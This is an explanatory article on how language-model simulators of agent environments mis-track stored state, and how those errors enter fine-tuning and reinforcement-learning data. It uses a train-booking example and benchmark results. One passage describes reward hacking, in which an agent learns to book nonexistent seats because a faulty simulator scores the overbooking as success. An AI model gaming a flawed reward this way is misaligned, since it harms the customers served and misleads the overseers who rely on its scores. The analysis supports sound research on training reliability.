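# Fidelity of simulators built by language models, and how their errors reach training data

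## Simulated environments and what it means for one to be faithful

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in several steps. It takes an action, such as running a command or calling a booking tool, reads the result, and chooses its next action based on it. The agent's environment is whatever responds to these actions and keeps the records they change. A coding agent's environment is a computer with a project's files on it, and a customer-service agent's is the company's database plus the customer. Agents gain much of their skill by practising in environments, and over the last few years developers have often used a second language model in place of the website, program or customer. This substitute is a simulator, and the working system it imitates is the real environment. A simulator has high fidelity when its replies, its changes to the records and its scores all closely match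 those of the real environment.

A trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task, with the agent's actions and the environment's replies in order. Developers use trajectories to improve an agent in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect attempts, usually by a stronger model, discard the failures, and train the agent to take the same actions in the same situations. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts each task many times, each attempt receives a score (the reward), and an update makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less so. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen team, Alibaba, 2026) distinguishes real reinforcement learning, where the agent practises on a live search engine or a running terminal, from simulated reinforcement learning, where a language model takes the environment's place.

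Training agents takes many environments. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, used 2,392 terminal tasks, each in a software container, with 16 attempts per task, or about 38,000 attempts in a single pass. Terminals are easy to copy, but an airline's reservation system is hard to copy and risky to open to a half-trained agent. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, list cost, safety risks and data privacy among the obstacles to using real systems, and add that no one can rewind a real system after a mistake. In a study of five text environments, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe an "experience bottleneck" in which realistic environments do not adapt to the agent, cover few situations and are hard to scale. The Qwen team plays down cost as a motive for simulation and stresses control. A simulator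 can be told to return incomplete results so that the agent has to ask again, which a live service does only by accident.

### Three seats left

Formally, an environment has a transition function, which gives the next state *s′* from the current state *s* and the action *a*; an observation function, which gives what the agent sees; and a reward function, which gives the score. The state is everything the environment stores, and the observation is usually a small part of it.

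For example, a tool might sell seats on a train that has three left. A customer asks the agent for four seats, or as many as remain. When the agent books one seat, the transition lowers the count from 3 to 2 and adds a line to the list of bookings, and the observation is the word "booked". After the agent finishes, a verifier (a program or written rubric that decides whether an attempt succeeded) awards 1 if the customer has three seats and knows that there is no fourth, and 0 otherwise.

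Suppose a language model simulates the tool. It returns "booked", as the real tool would, but leaves the count of available seats at 3. The agent then books a second, third and fourth seat and gets the same response each time, although the real tool would have refused the fourth. The simulator's verifier scores the attempt as a success because it finds four requests, four confirmations and no refusal.

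This kind of error is hard to catch because the visible part of the transition is correct. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example. Deleting a file may print nothing, but a later attempt to read it must fail, so a simulator has to record the deletion when it happens. Models often fail to track such changes. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven leading models a tool's code and current state and had them predict both the reply and the new state. For four of the models, 50 to 64% of the wrong states came with a fully correct reply on calls that changed three or more stored values. This task is easier than simulating from the conversation alone, where the model must first work out the current state.

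Simulators can also make the opposite mistake. *GlobeBench* (2026) points to cases in the same benchmark where the simulator invents a rule violation and blocks an action that the real system would accept. For example, our train tool might refuse to sell a second seat, claiming that customers may buy only one.

### Played, predicted or written

Language models can supply the parts of an environment in three ways, and the seat count goes wrong differently in each.

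A language model can simulate the environment turn by turn. It reads a description of the tool, the conversation so far and the agent's latest action, and writes the reply. A model in this role is a transition model, meaning that it predicts the next observation, the next state or both. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Simia, in which OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the tools' replies and, at the end, marked the attempt 1 or 0. In the simplest designs the state exists only in the text of the conversation. No program stores a count, for example, so nothing ensures that it drops from 3 to 2 when it should.

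A model can also skip the interaction and predict only the score, which makes it a reward estimator. This is useful when finding out the true score is slow. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based simulators, describes one model that writes an imaginary test report for each proposed software fix, so that only the most promising fix goes on to real tests. Another predicts which of two machine-learning solutions will perform better when a real run takes hours. In the train example, such a model would read the finished attempt and estimate whether the customer was properly served, without keeping a count that it could get wrong.

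Alternatively, a model can write the environment as code, which a computer then runs. The program stores the count in a variable or a database table. If it omits the line that subtracts one, the count stays at 3 on every run, for every agent. This is worse than an occasional lapse, but anyone who reads or tests the program can find the error and needs to fix it only once. The survey favours code where the rules are fixed enough to write down, and a model that plays the environment where its behaviour depends on broad knowledge of the world, as it does for the many less common websites.

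Language models were first used to simulate environments for testing agents rather than training them. In 2023, ToolEmu used GPT-4 to simulate the replies of software tools, so that researchers could look for dangerous behaviour in agents without connecting them to real systems. In 2024 another group prompted GPT-4 to predict how each action would change the state of small text games, and judged it unreliable as a simulator. Li and colleagues, in the 2025 study of five environments, note that earlier efforts mostly relied on prompting and on single-step accuracy. They instead trained simulators on tens of thousands of trajectories per environment, then took the actions agents had chosen in simulation and replayed them in the real environment. GPT-4's scores from 2024 are a poor guide to how well purpose-trained simulators perform now.

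### How the wrong count reaches the agent

Simulator errors reach training data most directly through the replies the agent reads. The agent chooses each action from a history that includes every earlier reply, so a false reply affects the actions that follow. For example, if the simulator never updates the number of seats available, an agent that checks availability before each purchase sees "3 seats left" every time and keeps buying. Over many such attempts, checking never changes the outcome, so the agent has no incentive to keep doing it. The gap between the simulated state and the true one also tends to grow as an attempt gets longer, which researchers call drift.

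Simulator errors can also reach training data through scores, which determine which attempts are kept. In supervised fine-tuning, a false success, meaning a failed attempt scored as successful, becomes an example for the model to copy. Simia's fine-tuning pipeline expanded about 5,000 airline and retail trajectories to 90,000, with a model writing the customer, the agent and the tool replies in a single pass. Automatic checks then repaired malformed tool calls and discarded attempts that used tools not on the list. Four well-formed bookings on a three-seat train would pass these checks. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit in general terms, writing that the output stays "bounded by the synthesizer's semantic correctness". The survey also describes a web-browsing system in which the agent and its simulator train together on successful attempts, so a false success could also teach the simulator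 its own mistake.

In reinforcement learning the score does more than admit or exclude an attempt: it sets the direction and size of the update. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt *i* earns reward *r_i*, and the group has mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, its advantage is

*A_i* = (*r_i* − *μ*) / *σ*

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the agent's choices in that attempt more probable, and a negative one makes them less so.

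Suppose a model attempts the train task four times. Two attempts book four seats. The third reads the count at the start, books three seats and tells the customer that there is no fourth. The last gives up without booking anything. Against the real system the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 0, and the advantages are −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 and −0.58, so the update strongly favours the honest attempt. In the faulty simulator the two over-booking attempts each score 1. The honest attempt scores 0, because the simulator's records still show three free seats and stopping there looks like giving up. The rewards are now 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The stuck seat count has reversed the sign of the advantage for three of the four attempts, and the honest attempt now gets the same advantage as the one that booked nothing.

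More practice does not fix this. Random errors in both directions, called noise, average out over enough attempts, but the effect of an error that always points the same way, called bias, grows with each attempt. An agent that learns to raise its score by exploiting a fault in the scoring, here by booking seats that do not exist, is reward hacking, even if it has nothing resembling a plan to cheat.

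The last route is through the tasks themselves, which simulators increasingly write. In *GenEnv* (2025), a model generates tasks and goals based on the agent's recent performance, aiming for a chosen level of difficulty. If it never writes a task in which the seats run out, the agent never practises telling a customer that none are left, even if every simulated reply is accurate. False scores would also distort the choice of tasks. If an agent were wrongly scored as succeeding when trains are full, the generator would move on to harder tasks even though the agent still handles full trains badly.

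The agent usually does not learn to repeat the simulator's false statements, because the standard practice in both kinds of training is masking. The update covers only the text that the agent wrote, its reasoning and its actions, and skips the environment's replies. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in practice, explains that rewarding or punishing the agent for those replies is meaningless because the tool produced them. The agent therefore learns what to do after reading "3 seats left", but not to write that reply itself.

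Some recent work breaks this rule on purpose. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned agents to predict the terminal's output as well as their own commands. This made little difference to the smaller of their two models right after fine-tuning, but after identical reinforcement learning that model solved 7.2% of a hard set of terminal tasks on a single attempt, against 5.6% for the conventionally trained version. The larger model did worse on single attempts (11.0% against 12.3%) but better with sixteen attempts per task (27.0% against 23.6%). *ECHO* (2026) adds a similar prediction target during reinforcement learning and reports that too much weight on it can make training collapse, with the agent settling into useless actions whose output is easy to predict. Both methods predict terminal output. If the same method were applied to a simulator's replies, masking would no longer protect the agent,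 which would learn directly that selling a seat leaves the count unchanged.

### Faithful and useful

Fidelity is a relation between a simulator and the real environment, while usefulness depends on whether an agent does better in the real environment for having used the simulator. The two often go together, but a simulator can have either one without the other.

Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured fidelity and usefulness separately in *How To Train Your World Model*. For fidelity, a judge model rated from 1 to 10 how closely predicted observations matched real ones. For usefulness, an agent proposed five actions, the simulator predicted the result of each, and the agent took the one with the most promising prediction. The usefulness score was the agent's reward relative to what it earned with perfect predictions. In an online-shopping environment, the simulator with the highest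 fidelity was also the most useful for all four models tested. In TextWorld, a set of text adventures, a less faithful simulator could be more useful. With the model Mistral-7B, a simulator that relied on a bare prompt scored 3.45 for fidelity and 0.63 for usefulness, while one that looked up similar past transitions scored 4.20 and 0.55. These results are only indirect evidence about training, because the agents used the simulators to plan and were not trained inside them.

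Part of the explanation is that similarity measures treat every word alike, while an agent's decision may depend on just one. A simulated page that reads "3 seats left" when the truth is 2 differs from the real page by a single character, and almost any similarity measure would pass it. In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered observations by removing either irrelevant content or the object that the agent needed for its next action. BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity in meaning, gave 0.86 to the harmless alteration and 0.97 to the harmful one, since the harmful one left more of the text intact. GPT-4o, used as a judge, made the same mistake, with scores of 0.47 and 0.82. The paper instead measures whether a fixed reference agent finds the recorded next action about as likely after the simulated observation as after the real one, which gave scores of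 0.76 and 0.10. However, this measure can only detect differences that the reference agent responds to.

Some simulators depart from reality and still train better agents for it. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, either in a real office-software environment or in Simia's imitation of it. On tasks involving two applications, the model trained in simulation succeeded 64.7% of the time, against 60.8% for the one trained in the real environment. On tasks involving three, the rates were 34.5% and 28.6%. In the example they examine, the real software returned a fixed, terse failure message, whereas the simulator explained that the proposed meeting clashed with a lunch break, and the agent corrected itself. The evidence is limited to one small model and one benchmark, and the explanation that more informative feedback helped rests on a single case.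 The Qwen team reports a similar result for web search, where training in a deliberately altered simulation led to a score of 50.3%, against 45.6% for training on a live search engine.

The talkative calendar and the stuck seat count are both unfaithful, but only the seat count changes which action is right. The calendar refuses the same meeting the real one would, just with a more generous wording, so what the agent learns there holds up in the real office. A fidelity measure that is useful for training has to distinguish these two errors, which requires checking the simulator's state as well as its replies.

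## Predicting how a tool call changes stored data

The stuck seat count comes from an error in a single step, where a call succeeded but a stored number that should have changed did not. How often language models make that mistake matters to Simia, the 2025 system in which o4-mini simulates the tools while a smaller model practises using them. Li and colleagues built Simia on the observation that a reasoning model can write believable tool replies without a database. In their example, an agent requests a customer's profile. The sample conversation in the simulator's prompt contains no such request, so the simulator takes what it can from the customer's reservation and fills the remaining fields with plausible values. The reply includes an email address, a home address in New York and a date of birth, all in the right format.

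### Replies with no database behind them

Simia uses this ability in two ways. For supervised fine-tuning, a language model first checks a small set of recorded attempts for completeness, consistent reasoning and correct format. GPT-5 or o4-mini then writes new attempts, each based on one that passed and a list of the tools. Besides the 90,000 airline and retail attempts, Li and colleagues expanded 76 office tasks, each confined to one application, into 30,000 attempts, and another 668 seeds from command-line work, online shopping and web browsing into 15,000.

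For reinforcement learning, o4-mini's prompt for each reply contains the tool descriptions, the reply formats, a reference attempt and the conversation so far. In the airline and retail version, o4-mini is instructed to reuse results from the reference attempt where they exist and to generate reasonable ones where they don't. The office version's prompt also has a slot for the task's test data, so o4-mini can see more than the paper's abstract suggests. Neither prompt includes the tools' code, and neither version keeps a separate record of the state.

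Li and colleagues tested the trained agents on τ²-bench, where a working program holds the airline's or shop's records and a language model plays the customer. Fine-tuning raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 36.9% to 58.9%, ahead of GPT-4o (54.2%) and almost level with GPT-4.1 (59.1%). An 8-billion-parameter model rose from 23.8% to 49.3%, but reached 35.7% when fine-tuned on the 5,000 original attempts alone. Part of that difference comes from the larger amount of training data. When the number of attempts was equal, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on simulated attempts still scored higher on τ²-bench than one trained on the originals, and about the same on office tasks.

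Reinforcement learning inside the simulator added much less on τ²-bench. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 49.3% to 51.0% and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 40.1% to 42.8%. Nearly all of Simia's gain in customer service therefore came from imitating attempts written by a stronger model. Reinforcement learning in the simulator helped more on office tasks, where it added about seven points and worked better than reinforcement learning in the real software.

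All of these results compare agents. Li and colleagues never checked individual replies against those of a real tool, so they don't know how often the simulator was wrong. They examined its behaviour closely only in the lunch-break case, where the departure from reality helped. They acknowledge that simulation may introduce "distributional bias", meaning that the simulated situations may differ systematically from real ones.

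A later replication, in *Democratizing Tool Learning* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. It ran Simia's reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, without the fine-tuning stage, as a baseline for a new method. The agent improved from 24% to 38% on airline tasks, but fell from 43% to 35% on retail and from 16% to 4% on telecom support. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a general test of tool use, it dropped from 87.8 to 32.4 on one set of single-turn problems and from 39.9 to 2.0 on multi-turn ones. The baseline probably got less care than Simia's developers would have given it, since Tang and colleagues were promoting a rival method. The single-turn problems also have no earlier calls whose effects could go missing, so the drop there looks more like over-specialisation than the result of practising on bad records. The replication still shows that Simia's gains depend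 on the training recipe and on the test.

### Four hundred single steps

Simia assumes that a language model can predict a tool's behaviour well enough to train on. Liu and colleagues tested that assumption one call at a time in EnvSimBench. The prompt supplies the call *a*, the tool's source code and the complete current state *s*, so the model doesn't have to infer the state from the conversation. The model returns a reply and a list of changes *D*, each of which adds, modifies or deletes a stored value.

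Running the tool's code gives the true reply *o* and the true new state *s′*, so no language model takes part in the marking. The first measure, Feedback Match, is 1 if the predicted reply is identical to *o*, character for character. The second, Config Match, is 1 if

apply(*D*, *s*) = *s′*

exactly, and 0 if a single stored value is missing, wrong or superfluous. In the train example, a simulator that replies "booked" and leaves the count at 3 scores 1 on Feedback Match and 0 on Config Match.

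The test steps come from EnvScaler, a system in which language models write environments as code. Liu and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini act for up to 30 steps in each of 191 such environments and recorded what the code did. From these records they chose 400 steps in 167 environments. In 100 of these steps, the call should leave the stored data unchanged (20 where it fails and 80 where it succeeds). The other 300 steps should change between one and twelve stored values, most often three to six.

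Liu and colleagues ran seven leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the range of Config Match across the seven, first for the original steps and then for a larger set built later. The larger set has 100 steps in every row from 0 to 12 changes.

| Stored values that should change | Config Match, original 400 steps | Config Match, larger set of 1,300 |
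|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 0–8% | 3–9% |
| 7 to 12 | 4–28% | 0–24% |

When a tool call should have changed the stored data, the models predicted the changes correctly 10 to 23% of the time. Their overall scores, from 32.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 42.3% for Qwen3.5-397B, are misleadingly high, because a simulator that never changed anything would score 25%. When a call should have made five or more changes, rewriting much of a record, many predictions listed no changes.

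The replies were far more accurate than the states. GLM-5 produced exactly the right reply on 80.5% of all steps and the right state on 41.0%. With five changes to the stored data, it got 90% of replies and 2% of states right.

### One password check, seven models

One of the steps that require five changes is a call to `verify_otp`, which checks a one-time password. If the password is right, the tool must mark the verification as done, store the time, update the attempt, mark the password as used and update the session. These five values are in three different parts of the stored data.

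Six of the seven models returned exactly the right reply, but none produced the right state. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 made the same three changes correctly (the attempt, the used password and the session) but left out the verification flag and the time. MiniMax-M2.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also got three changes right, though each got a different three. Qwen3.5 changed all five places but wrote a time 34 seconds too late. GPT-5.4 predicted no changes, and its reply was also wrong.

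Suppose a simulator used DeepSeek's version for later calls. The agent has read a success message, but the records now mark the password as used and the verification as not done. A later call that requires verification would fail, and the agent could not repeat the check with the same password. If the final score came from these records, it would penalise an agent that had done everything correctly.

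For four of the models, the usual error was a silent one like this, with the right reply but the wrong state. Liu and colleagues report that silent errors made up 50 to 64% of wrong states on steps with three or more changes. That looks too low, since their own breakdown by number of changes implies at least 61% for each of the four. Their range would fit if they divided by all steps with three or more changes, including those the model got right.

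Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 made fewer silent errors, largely because they tended to return only the message inside a reply, without its wrapper. Such replies fail an exact comparison even when the content is right. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models may be safer simulators, because a monitor that looks for mismatched replies would catch more of their errors. But the monitor needs the true reply for comparison, and there is little need for a simulator when the true reply is already available.

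Other errors do reach the agent, as false refusals. One call submitted three wildlife sightings, recorded more than eleven days apart, and the code accepted them all. DeepSeek rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them for supposedly invalid latitudes, including 38.75, which is valid. In another case, the state in the prompt listed a task as "in progress" and the call marked it complete. DeepSeek replied that the task was already completed, Gemini that it depended on something unfinished, and MiniMax that it did not exist. Liu and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's error to general knowledge of how task managers behave, which overrode the data in the prompt. An agent trained on such replies would learn to work around rules that the real system does not have.

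### How much of the failure the test creates

The main results come from models with reasoning switched off, whereas Simia relies on a reasoning model, so Liu and colleagues reran all seven models with reasoning enabled. Config Match on state-changing steps rose to between 19.0 and 24.7%, and overall scores rose to between 39.0 and 43.5%. DeepSeek gained most on state-changing steps, going from 10% to 19%, while GPT-5.4 did not change. On the same steps, Claude's replies went from 12% to 61% correct, which supports the view that formatting had lowered their earlier score, but its states improved by only about two points. Reasoning therefore does not explain the difference between the simulators in EnvSimBench and o4-mini in Simia, although o4-mini itself was not among the models tested.

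A fairer objection is that some values are impossible to predict from the code, such as the time when it runs or an identifier generated from that time. Between 23 and 28% of the wrong states on steps with three or more changes involved such a value. Counting all of those states as right, even where the model also missed other fields, as most models did on the password check, would raise accuracy on those steps to roughly 30 to 42% for the six models with available figures. That is several times their measured accuracy. In practice, an ordinary program can easily supply the time and the identifiers and leave the rest to the model.

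Exact match also gives a state with four of five values right the same score as one with none, and the chance of a perfect answer shrinks as the number of values grows, even if the model is equally good at each. Gemini got 81% of single changes right in the larger set. If it got each change right independently at that rate, it would get all five right about 35% of the time, but it did so 5% of the time. So the steep fall in accuracy comes partly from the scoring and partly from a real weakness on calls with several effects. Much of that weakness comes from leaving changes out. Where a call should have created a new record, such as a log entry, the models omitted it in 68 to 79% of the failures on steps with three or more changes.

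The original groups were small, with 25 steps each at one and two changes and as few as four at some higher counts, where a single step could move a score by 25 points. The larger set mostly solves this problem. Its bootstrap intervals, which estimate how much a score might vary with a different sample of steps, are 72 to 88% for Gemini at one change and 2 to 10% at five. However, the larger set weakens the paper's description of a "cliff" at three changes, because much of the drop has already happened by two.

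The number of changes is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Steps with seven changes are often easier to predict than steps with five, because many of the larger steps repeat one simple change. In one, a call blocks ten consecutive dates in a rental calendar, adding ten identical entries, and all six models that Liu and colleagues discuss predicted every change correctly. The hard cases are calls like the password check, where each value follows from a different rule.

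The reference behaviour comes from programs written by a language model, so a high score would show that a model can follow such programs, not that it can imitate a commercial booking system. More samples would not fix this limitation. *MCP-Persona* (2026) tested simulators against real software, but compared only their replies. It compared simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, with 50 recorded exchanges with the real service, half of them failures. A baseline simulator tended to return generic error messages where the real server gave specific codes. Simulated tools written as code scored roughly three times as high as the baseline on two measures of text overlap. The paper also recreated the data each exchange depended on, because a simulator can fail simply because a user's record is missing.

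### A small model trained to simulate

General ability did not help much, so Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters), on 6,230 recorded steps from environments outside the benchmark. It reached 45.3% Config Match overall, against 42.3% for the best of the seven large models, and nearly matched the best of them on replies (79.5% against 80.5%). On state-changing steps alone, its score works out at about 27%, against 23%. Its lead came from calls with one to four changes, and it scored 2% on calls with five.

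The mix of training examples mattered as much as their number. A version trained only on calls that change something scored slightly higher on states, at 47.5%, and would have ranked first on Config Match alone. But its replies were wrong on all 100 steps where nothing should change. According to Liu and colleagues, it answered with success messages where the tool would have returned an error or a plain result. An agent practising against that simulator would be told that its failed calls had worked.

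Liu and colleagues then used the specialist in EnvScaler, in place of the large models that help build and check new environments. EnvScaler keeps a generated environment only if it passes a quality threshold. With the specialist, 204 environments passed instead of 191, at less than a tenth of the cost. They admit that this test is partly circular, because the quality filter and the specialist's training data come from overlapping distributions. A more lenient checker would also let more environments through, and the test did not include training an agent in the 13 extra ones to check their quality.

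### Why agents improve anyway

A simulator that gets four out of five state changes wrong may still be useful for training. Simia's agents improved on benchmarks backed by real programs, and this is compatible with such a high error rate, mainly because the error rate and the benchmarks measure different things.

Config Match counts every stored value, including those that no later call reads. An agent in τ²-bench might cancel a booking and then end the conversation. If the simulator fails to log the cancellation time, nothing later in that conversation depends on it. Many of the agent's calls are also lookups that change nothing, and on such calls the models in EnvSimBench almost never invented a change. Simia's design hides some errors too, because it never writes out a state that could be wrong. Instead, o4-mini answers each new call from the whole conversation, which still shows the cancellation.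 The greater risk is an error in something that a later call needs but the conversation doesn't mention, such as the verification flag. These errors can also build up over a long attempt.

Tang and colleagues argue that practice needs consistent replies rather than true ones. An agent learning to use a weather service has to choose the right tool, pass the right city and date, and read the answer correctly, and it can learn this even if the simulated forecast is wrong. In support, they trained Qwen3-8B in an environment where an untrained copy of the same model wrote the tasks, the tools' replies, the user's messages and the scores. The agent improved on all six parts of their evaluation, though often by only a point or two. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave the tool replies 3.77 out of 5, the lowest mark for any part of the simulation. But the argument fits a weather service, which stores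 nothing on the agent's behalf, better than it fits a bank or a booking system. The tools in their main experiments came from a collection of public web services, so those experiments offer little evidence about the cases in which EnvSimBench found the worst errors.

Simulated replies also harm the scoring of attempts less than one might expect from the Config Match figures. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that keeps a running text summary of the state, such as the number of apples in a shopping cart. A language model judged multi-step attempts by GPT-4o whose success or failure was already known from the official test. The judge recognised 96.7% of the successes with replies from the real tools and 91.3% with simulated replies. It caught 87.5% of the failures in both conditions. The simulator therefore made the judge reject more good attempts but not accept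 more bad ones, at least on these tasks. This is the milder kind of error for training, since it mostly discards useful examples.

The evidence is thinnest on how much state errors harm an agent during training, because none of these studies measured both the errors and their effect on the agent. Simia came closest by comparing real and simulated office software. The simulator did better, but Simia did not record which simulated steps were wrong. EnvSimBench lists errors precisely but does not train an agent on them. An experiment could connect the two by training two agents on the same tasks, one against EnvScaler's programs and one against a language model imitating those programs, then testing whether the second agent fails more often on tasks that depend on values its simulator got wrong.

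## Whole episodes in simulated text worlds

When a language model plays the environment for a whole task, it bases each reply on its own earlier replies, so a mistake at step 3 becomes part of the history behind step 4. EnvSimBench could not measure this accumulation of errors, because its prompts supplied the true state before every call. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), first released in December 2025, tested for it directly. The study covered five text environments and replayed the actions agents had taken in simulation in the real environments.

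### Five environments and their simulators

In ALFWorld, an agent does household tasks, such as cooling a mug and putting it in a coffee machine. SciWorld is a simplified science laboratory, TextWorld generates short text adventures with keys and locked doors, and WebShop imitates an online shop. StableToolBench consists of single calls to web services, so it has no episodes.

Li and colleagues recorded GPT-4o making 40,000 attempts in each of the first three environments and 70,000 in WebShop, and kept the failed attempts in the training data. For StableToolBench they used 160,000 existing examples. They then fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, separately on each environment. The resulting simulators return each observation with a flag that is 1 once the task is complete.

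The ALFWorld and SciWorld simulators also start with a list of information hidden from the agent, such as which closed cabinet holds the mug, so they mostly keep track of known facts rather than guess. The TextWorld and WebShop simulators have no such list and must make up what is behind an unopened door or what a search returns. The lists can also contain errors. In the paper's SciWorld example, the task involves some tin in the kitchen, but the kitchen's entry repeats the description of the bathroom, so a simulator using that list would have to make up the kitchen.

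### Repeating the actions in the real environment

Li and colleagues measured single steps by exact match. They gave the simulator a true history and counted its prediction as correct only if both the text and the flag matched the record. For whole episodes they used three success rates. One is the agent's success in the real environment, and another is its success inside the simulator, according to the simulator's own flag. For the third, replayed success, they took the actions the agent had chosen in the simulator, executed them in order in the real environment, and checked whether the task was really complete. The consistency ratio is

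replayed success / real success

GPT-4o, for example, completed 58.0% of ALFWorld tasks in the real environment and 55.9% in the Qwen simulator. When its actions from the simulator were replayed in the real environment, they completed 57.4% of tasks, which is 0.99 times the rate it achieved by acting there directly.

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) points out that a log can confirm predictions only about actions that someone took. Replay can also test predictions about actions that no one took, and it exposes errors in the hidden state. If a simulator wrongly lets an agent through a locked door, the door stays shut in the real environment and the remaining actions usually fail.

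The table shows the main results. The "best prompted model" is the highest scorer among seven models available in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each given three worked examples in its prompt. The fourth column is the fine-tuned accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Environment | Exact match, best prompted model | Exact match, fine-tuned Qwen | Ten correct steps in a row, if errors are independent | Consistency ratio, Qwen simulator | Consistency ratio, Llama simulator |
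|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% | 99% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| SciWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% | 87% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% | 3% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| WebShop | 66.1% | 79.1% | 10% | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0% | 48.9% | n/a | n/a | n/a |

Fine-tuning helped in every case, though exact match exaggerates the benefit because a fine-tuned model also learns how the environment words its output. Three examples raised GPT-5's score on SciWorld from 13% to 49%. The fine-tuned simulators' scores are also much higher than the 10 to 23% that leading models scored on state changes in EnvSimBench, mainly because these simulators had trained on tens of thousands of attempts in the same environment and exact match checks only what the agent sees.

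Single-step accuracy did not predict consistency over whole episodes. The WebShop simulator was more accurate than the TextWorld one on single steps, but its consistency ratio was much lower.

### What a ratio near 1 can hide

The consistency ratio depends on how many tasks are solved, not on which ones. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks in the real environment, and the actions it took in the simulator also solve 50 when replayed in the real environment. The ratio is 1 whether these are the same 50 tasks or the other 50. For GPT-4o in ALFWorld, the two success rates are 58.0% and 57.4%, so the outcomes could differ on anywhere from under 1% to 85% of tasks. If success in one had nothing to do with success in the other, the outcomes would differ on about 49% of tasks, and the ratio would still be 0.99. Li and colleagues report only the rates, so the true figure is unknown. Some disagreement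 would be normal, because an agent that samples its actions does not solve the same tasks on every real run. A comparison of two real runs, which is missing, would show how much disagreement to expect from chance alone.

The ratio also leaves out the simulator's judgments of success or failure, which matter most for training. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent in TextWorld, the Qwen simulator marked every attempt as a success, but only 69% succeeded when replayed in the real environment, so 31% were false successes. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 24% were false successes. The opposite error occurred in SciWorld, where the simulator marked 46% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts as successes but 58% succeeded on replay. The simulator therefore wrongly failed at least 12% of all attempts, which Claude's consistency ratio of 0.88 does not reflect.

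Several ratios are also based on few tasks. GPT-4o-mini's ratio in WebShop is 0.16, and its replayed success rate of 0.97% is one success in 103 attempts. The averages in the table give less weight to such agents because they divide the average replayed success by the average real success. The plain mean of the seven WebShop ratios is 0.59, compared with 0.67 in the table.

Replay can also be too harsh. The agent chose its actions in response to simulated observations and cannot change them when the real environment responds differently. In a live attempt, it might notice that the door is still locked and look for the key.

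### How errors build up

If a simulator gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, it gets through *H* steps without an error with probability *p^H*. At SciWorld's 98.6% per step, that is about 65% for 30 steps and 49% for 50, the longest attempt Li and colleagues allowed when collecting their data.

This calculation treats every error alike, but what matters for training is how far errors distort the agent's reward. The classical result on that question is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved while studying how an agent should explore an unknown environment. They compared one agent's expected total reward in a true environment and in an approximate copy. Suppose every reward and every transition probability in the copy is within *α* of the true value, where *α* is of the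 order of

(*ε* / (*N* · *T* · *G*_max))²

The agent's expected totals in the two environments then differ by at most *ε*. Here *N* is the number of states, *T* the number of steps and *G*_max the largest possible total. Going by the inequalities in their proof, "of the order of" omits a constant of roughly 1/12 inside the brackets. The factor *N* makes this version useless for text, where the number of possible states is practically unlimited.

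Later versions measure the error in all the next-state probabilities together, so *N* disappears. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state one with explicit constants. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and *ε_R* is the largest error in a step's expected reward. The transition error *ε_T* is the largest gap between simulated and real next-state probabilities, summed over all possible next states. If the real environment is deterministic, *ε_T* is twice the simulator's error rate. Over *H* steps, the true expected total *V* and the simulated one *V̂* satisfy

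|*V* − *V̂*| ≤ *ε_R* · *H* + *ε_T* · *H*(*H* − 1) / 4

For tasks of no fixed length, a discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less, and the bound becomes

*ε_R* / (1 − *γ*) + *γ* · *ε_T* / (2(1 − *γ*)²)

where 1/(1 − *γ*) plays the part of the number of steps.

The transition-error term grows with the square of the number of steps, *H*, because a wrong transition can occur at any step and can change the reward at every later step. There are *H*(*H* − 1)/2 pairs of a step and a later step, and *ε_T*/2 is the share of probability misplaced at each step. A wrong reward affects only its own step, so the reward-error term grows in proportion to *H*.

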